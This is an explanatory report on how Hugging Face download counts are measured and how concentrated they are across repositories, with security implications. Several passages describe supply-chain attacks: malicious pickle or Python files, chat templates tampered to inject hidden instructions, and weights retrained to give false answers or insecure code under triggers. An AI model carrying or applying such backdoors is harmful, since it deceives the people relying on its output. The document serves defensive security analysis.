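# How downloads concentrate on a few public AI model repositories, and what that means for security

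## Model hubs, repositories and what a download is

A model hub is a public website that stores AI models and serves them to people and programs. The largest is Hugging Face, run by the company of the same name. By the autumn of 2026 it held more than three million public models, a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small web applications that run on the site), according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's own report. About two million new repositories, the folders that hold this material, appeared in the first ten months of the year. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the month's new repositories.

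Downloads are spread very unevenly over the three million models. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded repositories in July 2026 and found that the top 100 drew 53.4% of the group's downloads. Each of the millions of lower-ranked repositories has a small count, though the sample does not show their combined total. Many of the busiest repositories belong to someone other than the developer who trained the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes intermediaries who fine-tune well-known models, repackage them, or quantize them, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller machines. Both facts matter for security. An attacker who wants to reach many machines through a hub has a short list of repositories worth taking over or imitating, and defenders with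 limited time have roughly the same list to guard. How far that reasoning holds depends on what a hub counts as a download.

### Repositories, accounts and revisions

A repository is a named folder on a hub, owned by one account. The account may belong to a person, a company or a loose group of volunteers. A repository's full name joins the account and folder names with a slash, so `sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2` is the folder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in the account sentence-transformers. (The model in it turns sentences into lists of numbers that a search program can compare.) The part before the slash shows who published the files but not who trained the model, since anyone can open an account and upload a copy of someone else's work.

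Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, the system most programmers use to track changes in source code, and its *Hub documentation* describes them as "version-controlled folders". Whenever the owner changes something, Git records a commit, which is a snapshot of the whole folder, and computes a long identifier for it called the commit hash. A revision is any label that identifies one of these snapshots. A commit hash always leads to the same files, while a branch names a line of work and moves to the newest commit each time the owner adds one. The default branch is called "main". Owners can also rename or delete a repository, and Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* explains how to do both from a program.

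### From a line of code to files on a disk

Programs do most of the fetching, and it takes them one line. Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.25.1*, the description page of its Python library, has this example:

`snapshot_download("sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2")`

The library sends the name to the hub. Since the line specifies no revision, the library uses the newest commit on main. It gets the list of files in that commit and checks it against the cache, a folder on the local disk that keeps earlier downloads. It then downloads any missing files and returns the location of the completed folder, from which another library loads the model. Programmers often skip this line because Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, accepts a repository name directly and fetches the files in the background.

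Downloads usually fetch the latest version by default. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* covers this case first, and R Documentation's *hub_download* shows that a client for the statistical language R uses the main branch unless the user chooses something else. An unchanged line of code may therefore fetch different files tomorrow, and whoever controls the account decides which. Users can prevent this by adding a commit hash to the line. Hugging Face requires the full-length hash, not the seven-character abbreviation that Git users know. The line then keeps fetching the same files whatever the owner does later, but this does not help a user who chose a bad version to begin with.

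### The main file types

Most of a model's size comes from its weights, the numbers that training produces. The model also comes with small settings files, usually including one called `config.json`. The format of the weights greatly affects safety.

Many older model files, often with names ending in `.bin` or `.pt`, use pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can call ordinary Python functions, so opening a stranger's pickle file can run code the stranger wrote. Recent versions of PyTorch, the main library for training models, restrict by default which functions a pickle file can call.

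Hugging Face developed the safetensors format as a replacement. The file opens with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The format has no place for instructions, so reading the file doesn't run any code its publisher wrote.

GGUF is a file format for running models locally, for instance on a laptop. A single file holds the weights, the settings and usually a chat template, which is a small script that turns a conversation into the model's input text. Most of the quantized copies that people run at home are in this format.

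### How a repository can harm its user

The most direct danger is code that runs when a program loads the model or when a user sets it up. A malicious pickle file can run code on its own when loaded. Some models also include Python files, which Transformers will run if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. An attacker can also write installation instructions that lead the user to run a script. The code runs with the user's permissions, which on a developer's machine tend to include access to keys for other systems.

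An attacker can also hide instructions in the chat template without attacking the user's computer. The template runs on every exchange, normally to add the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A tampered template can also add an instruction, such as to recommend a certain website, either every time or only when the user's question contains a particular word. The user doesn't see the added text, and comparing the model's weights with the developer's doesn't reveal the tampering because the weights are unchanged.

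Altered weights are the hardest of the three to find. An attacker can train a model further so that it gives false answers on one subject, or writes insecure code under certain conditions, and otherwise behaves normally. Nobody can see this by reading through the model's billions of weights. Nearly all the numbers in a quantized copy differ from the original's even without tampering, so a checker would have to repeat the conversion with the same settings and compare the two results.

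Safetensors removes the risk that loading a pickle file will run malicious code, but a repository whose weights are all in safetensors can still contain a malicious Python file, template or set of weights. Malicious code compromises the machine that loads the model, whereas a malicious template or set of weights affects everyone who relies on the model's output, including people who have never heard of the hub.

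### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model's weights may fill one file or several dozen. If the hub counted every file, large models would show more downloads just because their weights are split into more files. According to its *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face avoids this by counting only requests for certain files in each repository, which it calls query files.

1. A program somewhere requests a file from a repository.
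2. The hub's servers check whether the file is a query file for that kind of model. By default `config.json` is one. Some libraries substitute a rule of their own: for NVIDIA's NeMo library, every file ending in `.nemo` qualifies.
3. If it is a query file, the servers add one to the count. They do this for GET requests, which retrieve the file, and equally for HEAD requests, which retrieve only a description of it, such as its size and version.

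Download counts include HEAD requests, so they can rise even when no weights are transferred. A library that loads a model by name commonly sends a HEAD request to check whether its cached copy is current. A machine that fetched a model months ago can thus add to this month's count each time it starts. A program that names an exact commit and already has the files can load them without contacting the hub, so its use is not counted. Public counts therefore overrepresent users who follow the latest version, who are also the users a malicious update would reach.

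Hugging Face has a separate rule for GGUF files. It counts every file downloaded, because each is complete in itself and no single library handles them all. The company acknowledges that someone who copies a whole repository is counted several times, but says most people take a single file. The table shows how downloads are counted under these rules in some typical cases, where `config.json` is the query file for everything except GGUF.

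| What happens | What the hub adds |
|---|---|
| A program fetches a whole model whose weights fill 30 files | Only the requests for `config.json` |
| A program checks whether its saved `config.json` is current | One |
| Someone copies one GGUF file | One |
| Someone copies a repository with 12 GGUF files | Twelve |
| A script fetches the weights and never requests `config.json` | Nothing |

The last case occurs in practice, and an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* gives it as the reason some counts stay at zero for months. A displayed zero is therefore weak evidence that nobody has the files, and the same caution applies to reports that hardly anyone downloaded a malicious repository before a hub removed it. The GGUF rule also makes counts hard to compare between repositories. A developer's original repository collects a count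 for every routine check of `config.json`, while a home user who has a GGUF file on disk has little reason to contact the hub again, so a thousand downloads of the original and a thousand of its GGUF conversion may represent quite different numbers of machines.

Hugging Face does not merge repeated requests from one user when it counts model downloads. It does for datasets, and its *Datasets Download Stats* describes counting everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download. Friedman points out that removing automated pipelines or repeat users from the model counts requires more detailed data than the public figure. Repository owners can buy some of that data. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a dashboard for paying organisations, with logs of individual requests on the most expensive plan. Both the dashboard and the logs cover only the organisation's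 own repositories, so an outsider comparing other people's models has only the raw count.

Hugging Face's own services have also raised download counts. In an early forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user named jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed about 11 downloads. The company confirmed that its hosted demonstration service loaded models the same way as any other program, and so increased the counter.

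The hub publishes two download totals for each model. Most people quote the total for the last 30 days, which can rise or fall. The other covers the repository's whole life and should only rise, but in June 2026 it fell for several popular models. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* records that Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, a loss of 8.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4% over the same days. The closing reply called this a known issue that the team was working on and gave no cause. Estimates of daily downloads made by subtracting one day's lifetime total from the next will therefore occasionally be negative.

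### The gap between a download and a use

Suppose a software team has a test server that starts with an empty disk 500 times a day and loads the same model by name each time. If each start counts as one download, the server adds 500 downloads a day and 15,000 to the 30-day figure, though perhaps five people work with the results. A company that downloads the same model once, keeps its own copy and uses it to serve a million people adds only one download. A month later, that download no longer counts towards the 30-day figure, even though the company still serves a million people with the model.

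Friedman found that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the repository in the line of code above, was the most downloaded on the site in July 2026, with 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, or about 99 a second. Around 17,000 such test servers could produce that entire figure. The real sources are surely more varied, but the public count is not enough to rule out that test servers made all the downloads.

Suppose an attacker controls the repository for one hour. The test server fetches the bad files about 21 times in that hour. If they contain malicious code, each fetch gives the attacker a foothold in the same organisation. The company is safe unless its single download falls within the hour. If it does, and the attacker has altered the weights or the template, a million people receive the model's corrupted answers. They go on receiving them after the hub has restored the repository, because the company works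 from its own copy. The attacker cares about reach, the number of machines or users that would receive a malicious file before someone removes it. The download count comes closest to measuring how often machines return to the hub, which is useful for judging the danger from malicious code but is a poor guide to how many people each machine serves.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a study of about 1,500 leading open language models, say that automated testing, bots and repeated fetching inflate download totals, particularly for small models. They suspect that the effect is stronger when a small model is the most convenient example of an unusual design, because programmers then use it in tests to represent all related models. They found so many unexplained jumps in their older data that they removed the extreme days before using it. AI agents also make traffic harder to interpret.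 Hugging Face's *agent usage*, a public dataset on which agents send requests to the hub, therefore separates an agent's share of requests from its share of users. An agent with 30% of the requests and 8% of the users would mean that a small group was running heavy automated jobs.

Lambert and Brand still conclude that downloads correlate strongly with every other usage measure they could find. Their figures support this better for broad trends than for single developers. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models drew 153.6 million downloads, more than twice the 71.2 million of the next eight major developers combined. Yet on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to hosted models, DeepSeek had the largest share among open models in January, at 31.1% of the text processed. Much of the difference comes from small models. Six Qwen3 models with at most eight billion parameters had 32.9 million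 downloads in February, about as many as six competing organisations combined, and automated tests inflate download counts most for small models.

Hugging Face's page for researchers calls download counts "useful but imperfect" and less reliable for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. Writing for the company's research data group, yjernite adds in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?* that virtual machines with changing addresses, private networks and the later removal of spam affect the number, and advises researchers to allow for this noise in their study designs. These distortions can easily reorder neighbours in a ranking, but they are much less likely to explain the gap between 255.4 million downloads and the 71,206 that Friedman found for the repository in 3,000th place.

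Much model traffic bypasses Hugging Face. Alibaba's ModelScope is another large hub. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, has its own model library, and the big cloud companies offer catalogues from which customers can start a model without visiting a hub. Many firms also keep an internal cache that downloads a model once and passes it on to every employee and server. Nearly all published measurements concern Hugging Face, so a model that people mostly get through Ollama or a cloud catalogue will look less used than it is.

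## How concentrated downloads are

Since 2024, researchers and Hugging Face have published at least seven counts of how concentrated downloads are on the site. In one count, 249 models accounted for 80% of all downloads, while in another, 2,875 models accounted for barely half. Much of the difference comes from what each count includes, but some of it is real disagreement, and one widely repeated figure is probably a mistake.

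### Top-k share, Gini coefficient and HHI

Take n repositories, rank them from most to least downloaded, and divide each one's downloads by the total. The results are shares, from s₁ for the busiest repository down to sₙ for the quietest, and they add up to 1. The top-k share is the part of all downloads that goes to the k busiest repositories:

`top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ`

The Gini coefficient measures inequality over the whole list:

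`Gini = (n + 1 − 2R) / n, where R = 1×s₁ + 2×s₂ + … + n×sₙ`

R is the average rank of a download. If all repositories have the same number of downloads, R is the middle of the list, (n + 1) / 2, and the Gini is 0. If one repository has all the downloads, R is 1 and the Gini is (n − 1) / n, which is almost 1 for a long list.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

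`HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²`

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. A repository with 1% of downloads adds only 0.0001 to the index, so the index mostly reflects the largest repositories. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally large repositories that would produce the same value.

Suppose five repositories have 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 downloads. The top-1 share is 60% and the top-2 share is 80%. R, the sum of each repository's share multiplied by its rank, is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.24 + 0.2 = 1.74, so the Gini is (6 − 3.48) / 5, or 0.50. The HHI is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0036 + 0.0016, or 0.42, the same as for 2.4 repositories of equal size. If people upload another 95 repositories and nobody downloads them, the Gini rises to 0.98, while the top-1 share, top-2 share and HHI stay the same.

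| Measure | Five repositories | The same five and 95 unused ones |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 60% | 60% |
| Share of the busiest fifth | 60% | 100% |
| Gini | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| HHI | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Adding enough unused repositories to a model hub can nearly double the Gini coefficient and leave the busiest fifth of repositories with all the downloads, even though nothing has changed for anyone who downloads a model. Hubs collect unused repositories quickly. Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million public model repositories to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's Summer 2026 report. The share of downloads going to "the top 1% of models" therefore tends to rise even if people's habits stay the same. For security work, the most useful of these measures is the top-k share, the share of downloads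 going to a fixed number of top repositories, because a review team can check a certain number of repositories, not a percentage of a growing total.

### Counts of the whole hub

In an early large count, Osborne, Ding and Kirk found that over 70% of 348,181 models had no downloads and 1% had 99% of the total (*The AI Community Building the Future?*, 2024). A study of text-classification models, which sort texts into categories, found that same year that the top 0.1% had 94.85% of downloads. In February 2025, Bhandari, Chen and Gao reported in a paper on forecasting the growth of open models that 249 of 714,018 models had 80% of downloads. According to 华尔街见闻's summary, the Summer 2026 report found that 1.5% of the 2.96 million repositories had 99.2% of downloads.

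Percentages make the 2024 and 2026 results look almost identical. Turned into numbers of repositories, they look quite different.

| Source | Models in the count | Busiest group | Its share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024 | 348,181 | about 3,500 (1%) | 99% |
| Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025 | 714,018 | 249 (0.03%) | 80% |
| 华尔街见闻 on the Summer 2026 report | 2.96 million | about 44,400 (1.5%) | 99.2% |

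Covering 99% of downloads took about 3,500 repositories in the first count and about 13 times as many in the last. Part of this growth may come from the periods the counts cover, since a lifetime total includes past downloads of models that were popular years ago, while a 30-day total includes only recent downloads. Still, the number of repositories that account for most downloads has probably grown a good deal, while the number of other repositories has grown so fast that the top group's share of all repositories has hardly changed.

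Downloads are more concentrated by account than by repository, because a large account owns many repositories. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community article from October 2025, attributes 80.22% of the hub's downloads to 50 accounts. Anyone who takes over an account gets all of its repositories at once, so for some attacks the list of top accounts matters more than any ranking of models.

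### The July 2026 snapshot

Friedman gives the most detailed recent figures, using raw 30-day download counts from July 9, 2026 for the 3,000 most downloaded repositories. Together, these repositories had 2.81 billion downloads. The top repository accounted for 9.1% of them, the top 10 for 24.8%, the top 100 for 53.4%, the top 500 for 79.1% and the top 1,000 for 89.2%. The median repository had about 197,500 downloads.

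The Summer 2026 report supports the largest of these numbers. 华尔街见闻 gives 1.55 billion downloads from January to July for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the sentence-comparing model at the top of Friedman's list. That is about 221 million a month, fairly close to Friedman's 255.4 million for one 30-day period, so the model's lead was not a brief spike.

Friedman puts the Gini coefficient of the sample at about 0.78. That is high, but the sample leaves out nearly three million repositories on the hub with few or no downloads, and adding them would bring the Gini close to 1. It would also lower every top-k share, since the missing repositories account for some downloads.

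The HHI, by contrast, is low. Friedman did not calculate it, but the published shares imply a value of 0.012 or a little more, and certainly below 0.03. About 83 repositories of equal size would produce an HHI of 0.012. By the standard that economists apply to firms, no repository comes close to dominating the hub. An attacker who wanted half of the sample's downloads would have to control dozens of repositories, and even the top one would provide less than a tenth.

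### Counting people instead of requests

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Shayne Longpre of MIT and eight colleagues, defines what it counts more carefully than any other study. Four of the nine work at Hugging Face, which gave the team access to internal records. The weekly data cover June 2020 to August 2025.

The counting works in three steps.

1. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. The test server that starts 500 times a day would add 30 downloads a month instead of 15,000. The rule keeps repeated activity on different days as a sign of continuing use.
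2. The team drops every model with fewer than 200 downloads over its whole life, on the view that such counts often come from automatic processes or from the developer alone. This leaves 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the hub, and these have 97.6% of all downloads.
3. For its main results the team counts a download only if it took place within a year of the model's creation. The paper calls this the rolling window filter.

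Old models get many downloads from software that nobody has updated. In the paper's example, automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Longpre and colleagues argue that downloads in a model's first year reflect what people actually choose, while later downloads increasingly come from old scripts.

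These steps remove many downloads from the count. The study counts 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over five years, while Friedman's raw figures show 2.81 billion for 3,000 models in one month. The hub grew quickly between the two counts, but growth alone can't plausibly explain the gap.

The steps also reduce the top models' share of downloads. In the study's all-time list, which uses the one-year window, the leading model is adetailer, a set of detectors used to touch up faces in generated pictures. It has 2.9% of downloads, and the top ten models together have 16.2%. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 leads with 2.8%, and the top ten have 13.2%. In Friedman's raw counts, the leader has three times as large a share, and the top ten have 24.8%. The comparison is rough because the populations differ, but much of the extreme concentration in public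 counts seems to come from machines that repeatedly download the same few old models.

Whether to remove such machines depends on what is being measured. The one-year window makes sense for a history of which models people prefer. But an estimate of an attacker's reach would miss many relevant downloads if it used that window, because an unattended script that fetches a years-old model will fetch a malicious new version just as readily. 华尔街见闻 reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 came out that year and that 13 date from 2022, though some of the 13 may be older, since Hugging Face did not record creation dates before 2022. The one-year window would give those 13 a count of zero for 2026. The one-download-a-day rule is less of a problem for that estimate, since it comes closer than the raw figure to counting separate victims.

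The team could include only models that were still public when it collected the data, so the record also leaves out models that owners had withdrawn or Hugging Face had removed, including malicious ones.

### A fall until 2024 and a rise in 2025

*Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that concentration fell for much of the five-year period and then partly returned. Before late 2022, the 100 largest developers had over 90% of downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI alone had between 40% and 60%. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of hobbyists and small groups began to publish their own versions. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than half, and the HHI fell steeply, above all in early 2024. Concentration rose again in 2025, as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads.

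The paper gives few exact values for these curves, and one pair looks reversed. It reports a 2021 HHI of around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. But grouping developers into countries cannot lower the index, because (a + b)² is never smaller than a² + b². If both values are based on the same downloads, the 0.6 must be for countries and the 0.3 for developers. This also fits better with the shares in the text, where the United States had more than 60% and no three companies together had more than 60%.

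The one-year window might itself have produced the pattern, so the team repeated the analysis with a six-month window and with no window. The fall and the rise were both sharper with the six-month window. The general pattern remained with no window, though old models strongly influenced the results for later years. The published checks cover only developers and countries. Individual repositories show the same fall and rise under the one-year window, but the study includes no test of them with other windows. This gap matters for security because an attacker has to choose between individual repositories.

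Some of the developer results also credit each download to the maker of the original model, so a download of a volunteer's quantized copy of a Qwen model counts toward Alibaba. That is reasonable for a study of influence but would mislead a security team, because the volunteer controls the files. The study's list of leading accounts appears to avoid this problem, since volunteer groups that mostly repackage other people's models rank high on it. The top ten accounts on that list have 41.5% of all-time downloads and 53.4% of downloads of models from the most recent year.

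### The 49.6% figure

In its Spring 2026 report, Hugging Face (2026) wrote that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of all models, account for 49.6% of all downloads. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats these figures in rounded form and credits Hugging Face's data.

The same percentage, 49.6%, appears in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, but there it is the share of all downloads that went to a set of important models chosen for people to examine by hand. To build the set, the team took the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks in the data and merged the lists. Many models stayed on the list for months, so the 53,000 places went to only 2,875 different models.

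Hugging Face gives no source for its sentence, but the same four employees wrote its report and worked on the study, which the report cites repeatedly for other results. Most likely, someone shortened "the top 200 models of each week" to "the top 200 models". In the study's data, the 200 most downloaded models must account for less than 49.6% of downloads, because the other 2,675 or so models included in that figure each reached a weekly top 200 and so had a meaningful number of downloads too.

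A security team that read the Spring report would expect to cover half of all downloads by checking 200 repositories once. By the study's count, it would need to check 2,875 and keep adding to the list. After the first week's 200, the other 2,675 models joined over 264 weeks, about ten a week on average.

### How many models pass 200 downloads

Figures for the share of models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads are harder to reconcile. In August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200, which leaves about 55% with fewer. Hugging Face likewise put the share at about half in March 2026. But the Summer 2026 report put it at 85.6%, according to 华尔街见闻. That leaves about 426,000 of 2.96 million models with at least 200 downloads, half as many as a year earlier.

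Lifetime totals should only go up, so the number of models above 200 downloads should have grown. New uploads can't explain why it fell. Even if every model added since August 2025 had failed to reach 200, the 851,000 models already above it would still make up 29% of the larger hub, so no more than 71% could be below. Removals could explain the fall only if owners or the hub had deleted about half of all moderately used models. The unexplained drop in June 2026 cut the lifetime totals of some popular models by around a tenth, which is too little to push so many models below 200. The study counted at most one download per user per day, which should give lower counts than the public method and put fewer models above 200, but it found more.

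The two figures may disagree because the public count includes only requests for query files, which can leave a repository at zero. The study's all-time top ten includes repositories named "misc", "dependencies" and "fav_models". These sound like folders of loose files, whose downloads the public count could easily miss. If the internal records count requests for any file, many more models would pass 200. Neither source gives this explanation, however, and the Summer figure comes from a news summary, which may have garbled it. Until the disagreement is resolved, the share of models with almost no use could be anywhere from about half to six-sevenths.

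The disagreement affects the most-downloaded models much less. In both sources, nearly all downloads go to a small minority of models. The study found that the models with fewer than 200 downloads, about a million of them, accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. In the Summer report, the least-downloaded 98.5% of repositories accounted for 0.8%.

The hub may also have changed how it counts downloads. In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *The ATOM Report*, reported a fall of roughly 30% in counted downloads, and users are very unlikely to have lost interest that quickly. If the counting did change, totals from before and after October are not comparable. Each repository's share could also shift, because a stricter rule would remove the most downloads from repositories that automated systems fetch, and many of those are among the most downloaded.

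### Whether downloads follow a power law

Friedman describes the distribution as "power-law-like", a label that people often attach to very unequal rankings. Under a power law, the downloads of the repository at rank r are

`d(r) = d(1) / rᵃ`

for some fixed exponent a. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line, and a is its steepness. With a = 1 the repository in second place has half as many downloads as the leader and the one in tenth place a tenth. To get the shares over 3,000 repositories, divide each 1/r by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/3,000, which is about 8.58.

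| Busiest repositories | Share under the 1/rank law | Share in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Top 10 | 34.1% | 24.8% |
| Top 100 | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| Top 500 | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Top 1,000 | 87.2% | 89.2% |

The law matches the top 500 repositories' share of downloads exactly, but only because two errors cancel. It overestimates the top ten's share by 9.3 percentage points and underestimates the share of the next 490 by the same amount.

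A different exponent doesn't solve the problem. Setting a to 0.94 gives the right share for the most downloaded repository and almost the right share for the top 100. But it puts the top 500's share at about 74%, five points too low, and predicts about 141,000 downloads for the 3,000th-ranked repository, which had 71,206.

No single power-law exponent fits the whole range. Between the first repository and the median one, at about rank 1,500, downloads fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank, with an exponent of 0.98. Between rank 1,500 and rank 3,000, they fall by a factor of 2.8, an exponent of 1.47. The line on the logarithmic chart therefore bends downwards, whereas a power law would be straight.

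A log-normal distribution does bend this way. In a log-normal distribution the logarithms of the download counts follow the ordinary bell curve, with some average μ and some spread σ. The difference between the two shapes is easiest to see in the logarithm of how common a count of x downloads is:

`power law: −α ln x + constant`

`log-normal: −(ln x)² / (2σ²) + (μ/σ² − 1) ln x + constant`

(Here α = 1 + 1/a, where a is the exponent for ranks.) The only real difference is the squared term, which curves the line. When the spread σ is large, as it must be on a hub where counts run from zero to hundreds of millions, the squared term is small and the curve can look straight over a long stretch. Data from only the top of the list, such as Friedman's 3,000 repositories (the busiest 0.1% of the hub), cover only such a stretch.

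*Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) explains why a chart that looks straight is weak evidence of a power law. Its method estimates the count above which a power law might hold and fits the exponent to the data above that count. It then generates artificial data from the fitted law, checks how often they stray from it as far as the real data do, and compares the fit with that of other curves, including the log-normal. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied the method to 24 data sets that other researchers had considered power laws. Only the frequencies of words in English text convincingly favored a power law over all the alternatives, and in many other cases the log-normal fitted about as well. The two curves are so similar over a realistic range that distinguishing them takes a lot of data.

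Friedman's published shares are too few for that method, which needs individual download counts. They are evidence against a single power law for all 3,000 repositories, but a power law could still begin somewhere among the few hundred most downloaded. Nor do they establish that the log-normal is right, since other curves also bend downwards.

The choice of curve affects the estimate of how many downloads the sample leaves out. If downloads continue to fall in proportion to rank after the 3,000th repository, the remaining three million or so repositories would add about 1.5 billion downloads a month, and the top 100 would have only 35% of the hub's total. If the steeper fall between ranks 1,500 and 3,000 continues instead, the remaining repositories would add about 440 million, and the top 100 would have 46%.

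In the Summer 2026 report, repositories outside the busiest 44,400 account for 0.8% of downloads. This fits the steeper curve, which predicts about 3%, better than the 1/rank law, which predicts about 21%. The comparison is loose because the report seems to use lifetime totals and Friedman a single month, but that alone can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 21%. The top 100 therefore probably had between 46% and 53% of the hub's raw downloads in July 2026, and the top 200 somewhat more than half. So the Spring report's sentence about 200 models is roughly right for the public monthly counts, although it seems to rest on a misreading.

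## Why downloads gather on a few repositories

A repository can reach the top of the download ranking even if few people choose it. Once somebody writes its name into a popular program, everyone who runs the program downloads it, and most of them never learn that it exists.

### Defaults and automated tests

ADetailer, an add-on for image generators, finds the faces and hands in a finished picture so that the generator can redraw them in more detail. It gets the small detector models it needs from a repository called adetailer in the account of one person, Bingsu. The user installs the add-on and picks a detector from a menu, and the add-on handles the download in the background. Most of the detectors are `.pt` files, an older format that can contain code.

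This repository is first on the all-time download list in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and another set of detectors, yolo-world-mirror, is third. Together they have 5.3% of downloads, the same share that the study reports for Bingsu's whole account. That share ranks Bingsu, an individual, third among all developers, behind Google and the makers of Stable Diffusion but ahead of Facebook. The study counts at most one download per user per day, so a few busy servers can't explain the figure. Downloads triggered by a default in popular desktop software still add up under that rule, because each person who starts the program is a different user.

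Defaults also add to the downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that compares sentences. Most programmers run it with Sentence Transformers, a Python library that fills in its own account on the hub when they write only the model's short name. Chroma, a database for searching text by meaning, uses the same model when a programmer connects it to Sentence Transformers without naming another. The one-line example on the description page of Hugging Face's own library also fetches it. Programmers copy such examples and leave the model's name in their code.

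Automated tests involve people even less. The tests for vLLM keep fetching OPT-125M because they have to load some model, a small one saves time, and the quality of its answers doesn't matter. A malicious file could still do serious damage, since test machines often hold the keys a project uses to publish its software.

### Age and habit

None of the 25 most downloaded repositories of 2026 is new, and 13 date from 2022 or earlier. The most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, came out in 2021, according to the developer's article *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 256M downloads* (morinaga, 2026).

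Better models of its kind exist. One of them, bge-m3, scores higher on multilingual tests but has only 36 million downloads against 256 million. morinaga attributes the gap to the work of switching. A search system turns each document into a list of numbers in advance, then does the same to each user's query and looks for the nearest stored list. This works only if the same model produced both lists, because each model arranges its numbers differently. To change models, a company with ten million documents has to process all of them again and rebuild its index. Many teams find the old model accurate enough and don't bother. The old model also has only 22 million parameters and runs quickly without a graphics card, so running costs give them little reason to switch.

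This is only one developer's account, but figures on model size are consistent with it. 华尔街见闻 reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, while models with more than 100 billion have 1%. Part of the difference is due to age, since the large models are generally newer. But the difference persisted in 2026, when models above 70 billion parameters drew only 3% of downloads.

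### Rankings and preferential attachment

Habit keeps people using a popular model, and visibility probably helped it attract so many users in the first place. The hub lets people sort models by downloads or likes, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From the Best* that models near the top of a sorted list are easier to find and more likely to be reused. Each new download helps keep a model near the top, where more people see it.

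The standard mathematical model of this kind of cumulative advantage is preferential attachment, which the economist Herbert Simon analysed in the 1950s. Downloads arrive one at a time. With a small probability p, the next download goes to a new repository. Otherwise it goes to an existing one, and the chances are proportional to the downloads each already has:

`chance that repository i gets the next download = (1 − p) × dᵢ / t`

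Here dᵢ is the repository's downloads so far and t is the total for the whole hub. A repository with 900 downloads is nine times as likely to get the next one as a repository with 100. When p is small, each repository's count roughly doubles whenever the hub's total doubles. If a repository got its first download when the total stood at s, its expected count is about

`dᵢ = (t / s)^(1 − p)`

A new repository appears once in every 1/p downloads, so the one that arrives in rth place has s = r / p. Putting this into the formula gives

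`d(r) = (p × t / r)^(1 − p)`

This is a power law in rank with exponent a = 1 − p. The tail is heavy because growth compounds. All repositories grow at the same percentage rate, so the earliest have doubled many more times than the latest, which are far more numerous.

Hugging Face gained about 76,000 model repositories a month in early 2026, while its 3,000 busiest repositories alone drew 2.81 billion downloads a month. That makes p about 0.00003, so the predicted exponent is almost exactly 1. This is close to the 0.98 in Friedman's July 2026 figures for the range from the most downloaded repository to the median one, but downloads below the median fall much more steeply than predicted.

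The rule also implies that rank matches order of arrival on average, so newcomers should hardly ever overtake older repositories. Yet 12 of the top 25 repositories date from 2023 to 2025 and have passed thousands of older ones. Downloads by restarting servers don't fit the rule either, because they don't depend on a repository's rank. Preferential attachment more plausibly describes an earlier step, when a programmer or tutorial writer chooses which name to put in the code. That choice may lead to millions of downloads or none, depending on how far the code spreads. The shape of the curve doesn't show which explanation is right, since several processes produce similar shapes.

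### Documentation and metadata

Owners can also try to make a repository easier to find and use. To see whether popular repositories differ in this way, Wu and colleagues collected data on all 2.67 million public models on February 28, 2026. They removed those that were less than 180 days old, smaller than 300 MiB or had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. For each they measured 31 features, including the length of the model card (the description on a model's page), the number of code examples and whether the labels named a task and a software library. They compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%, leaving out the tenth in between to sharpen the contrast, and did the same for likes.

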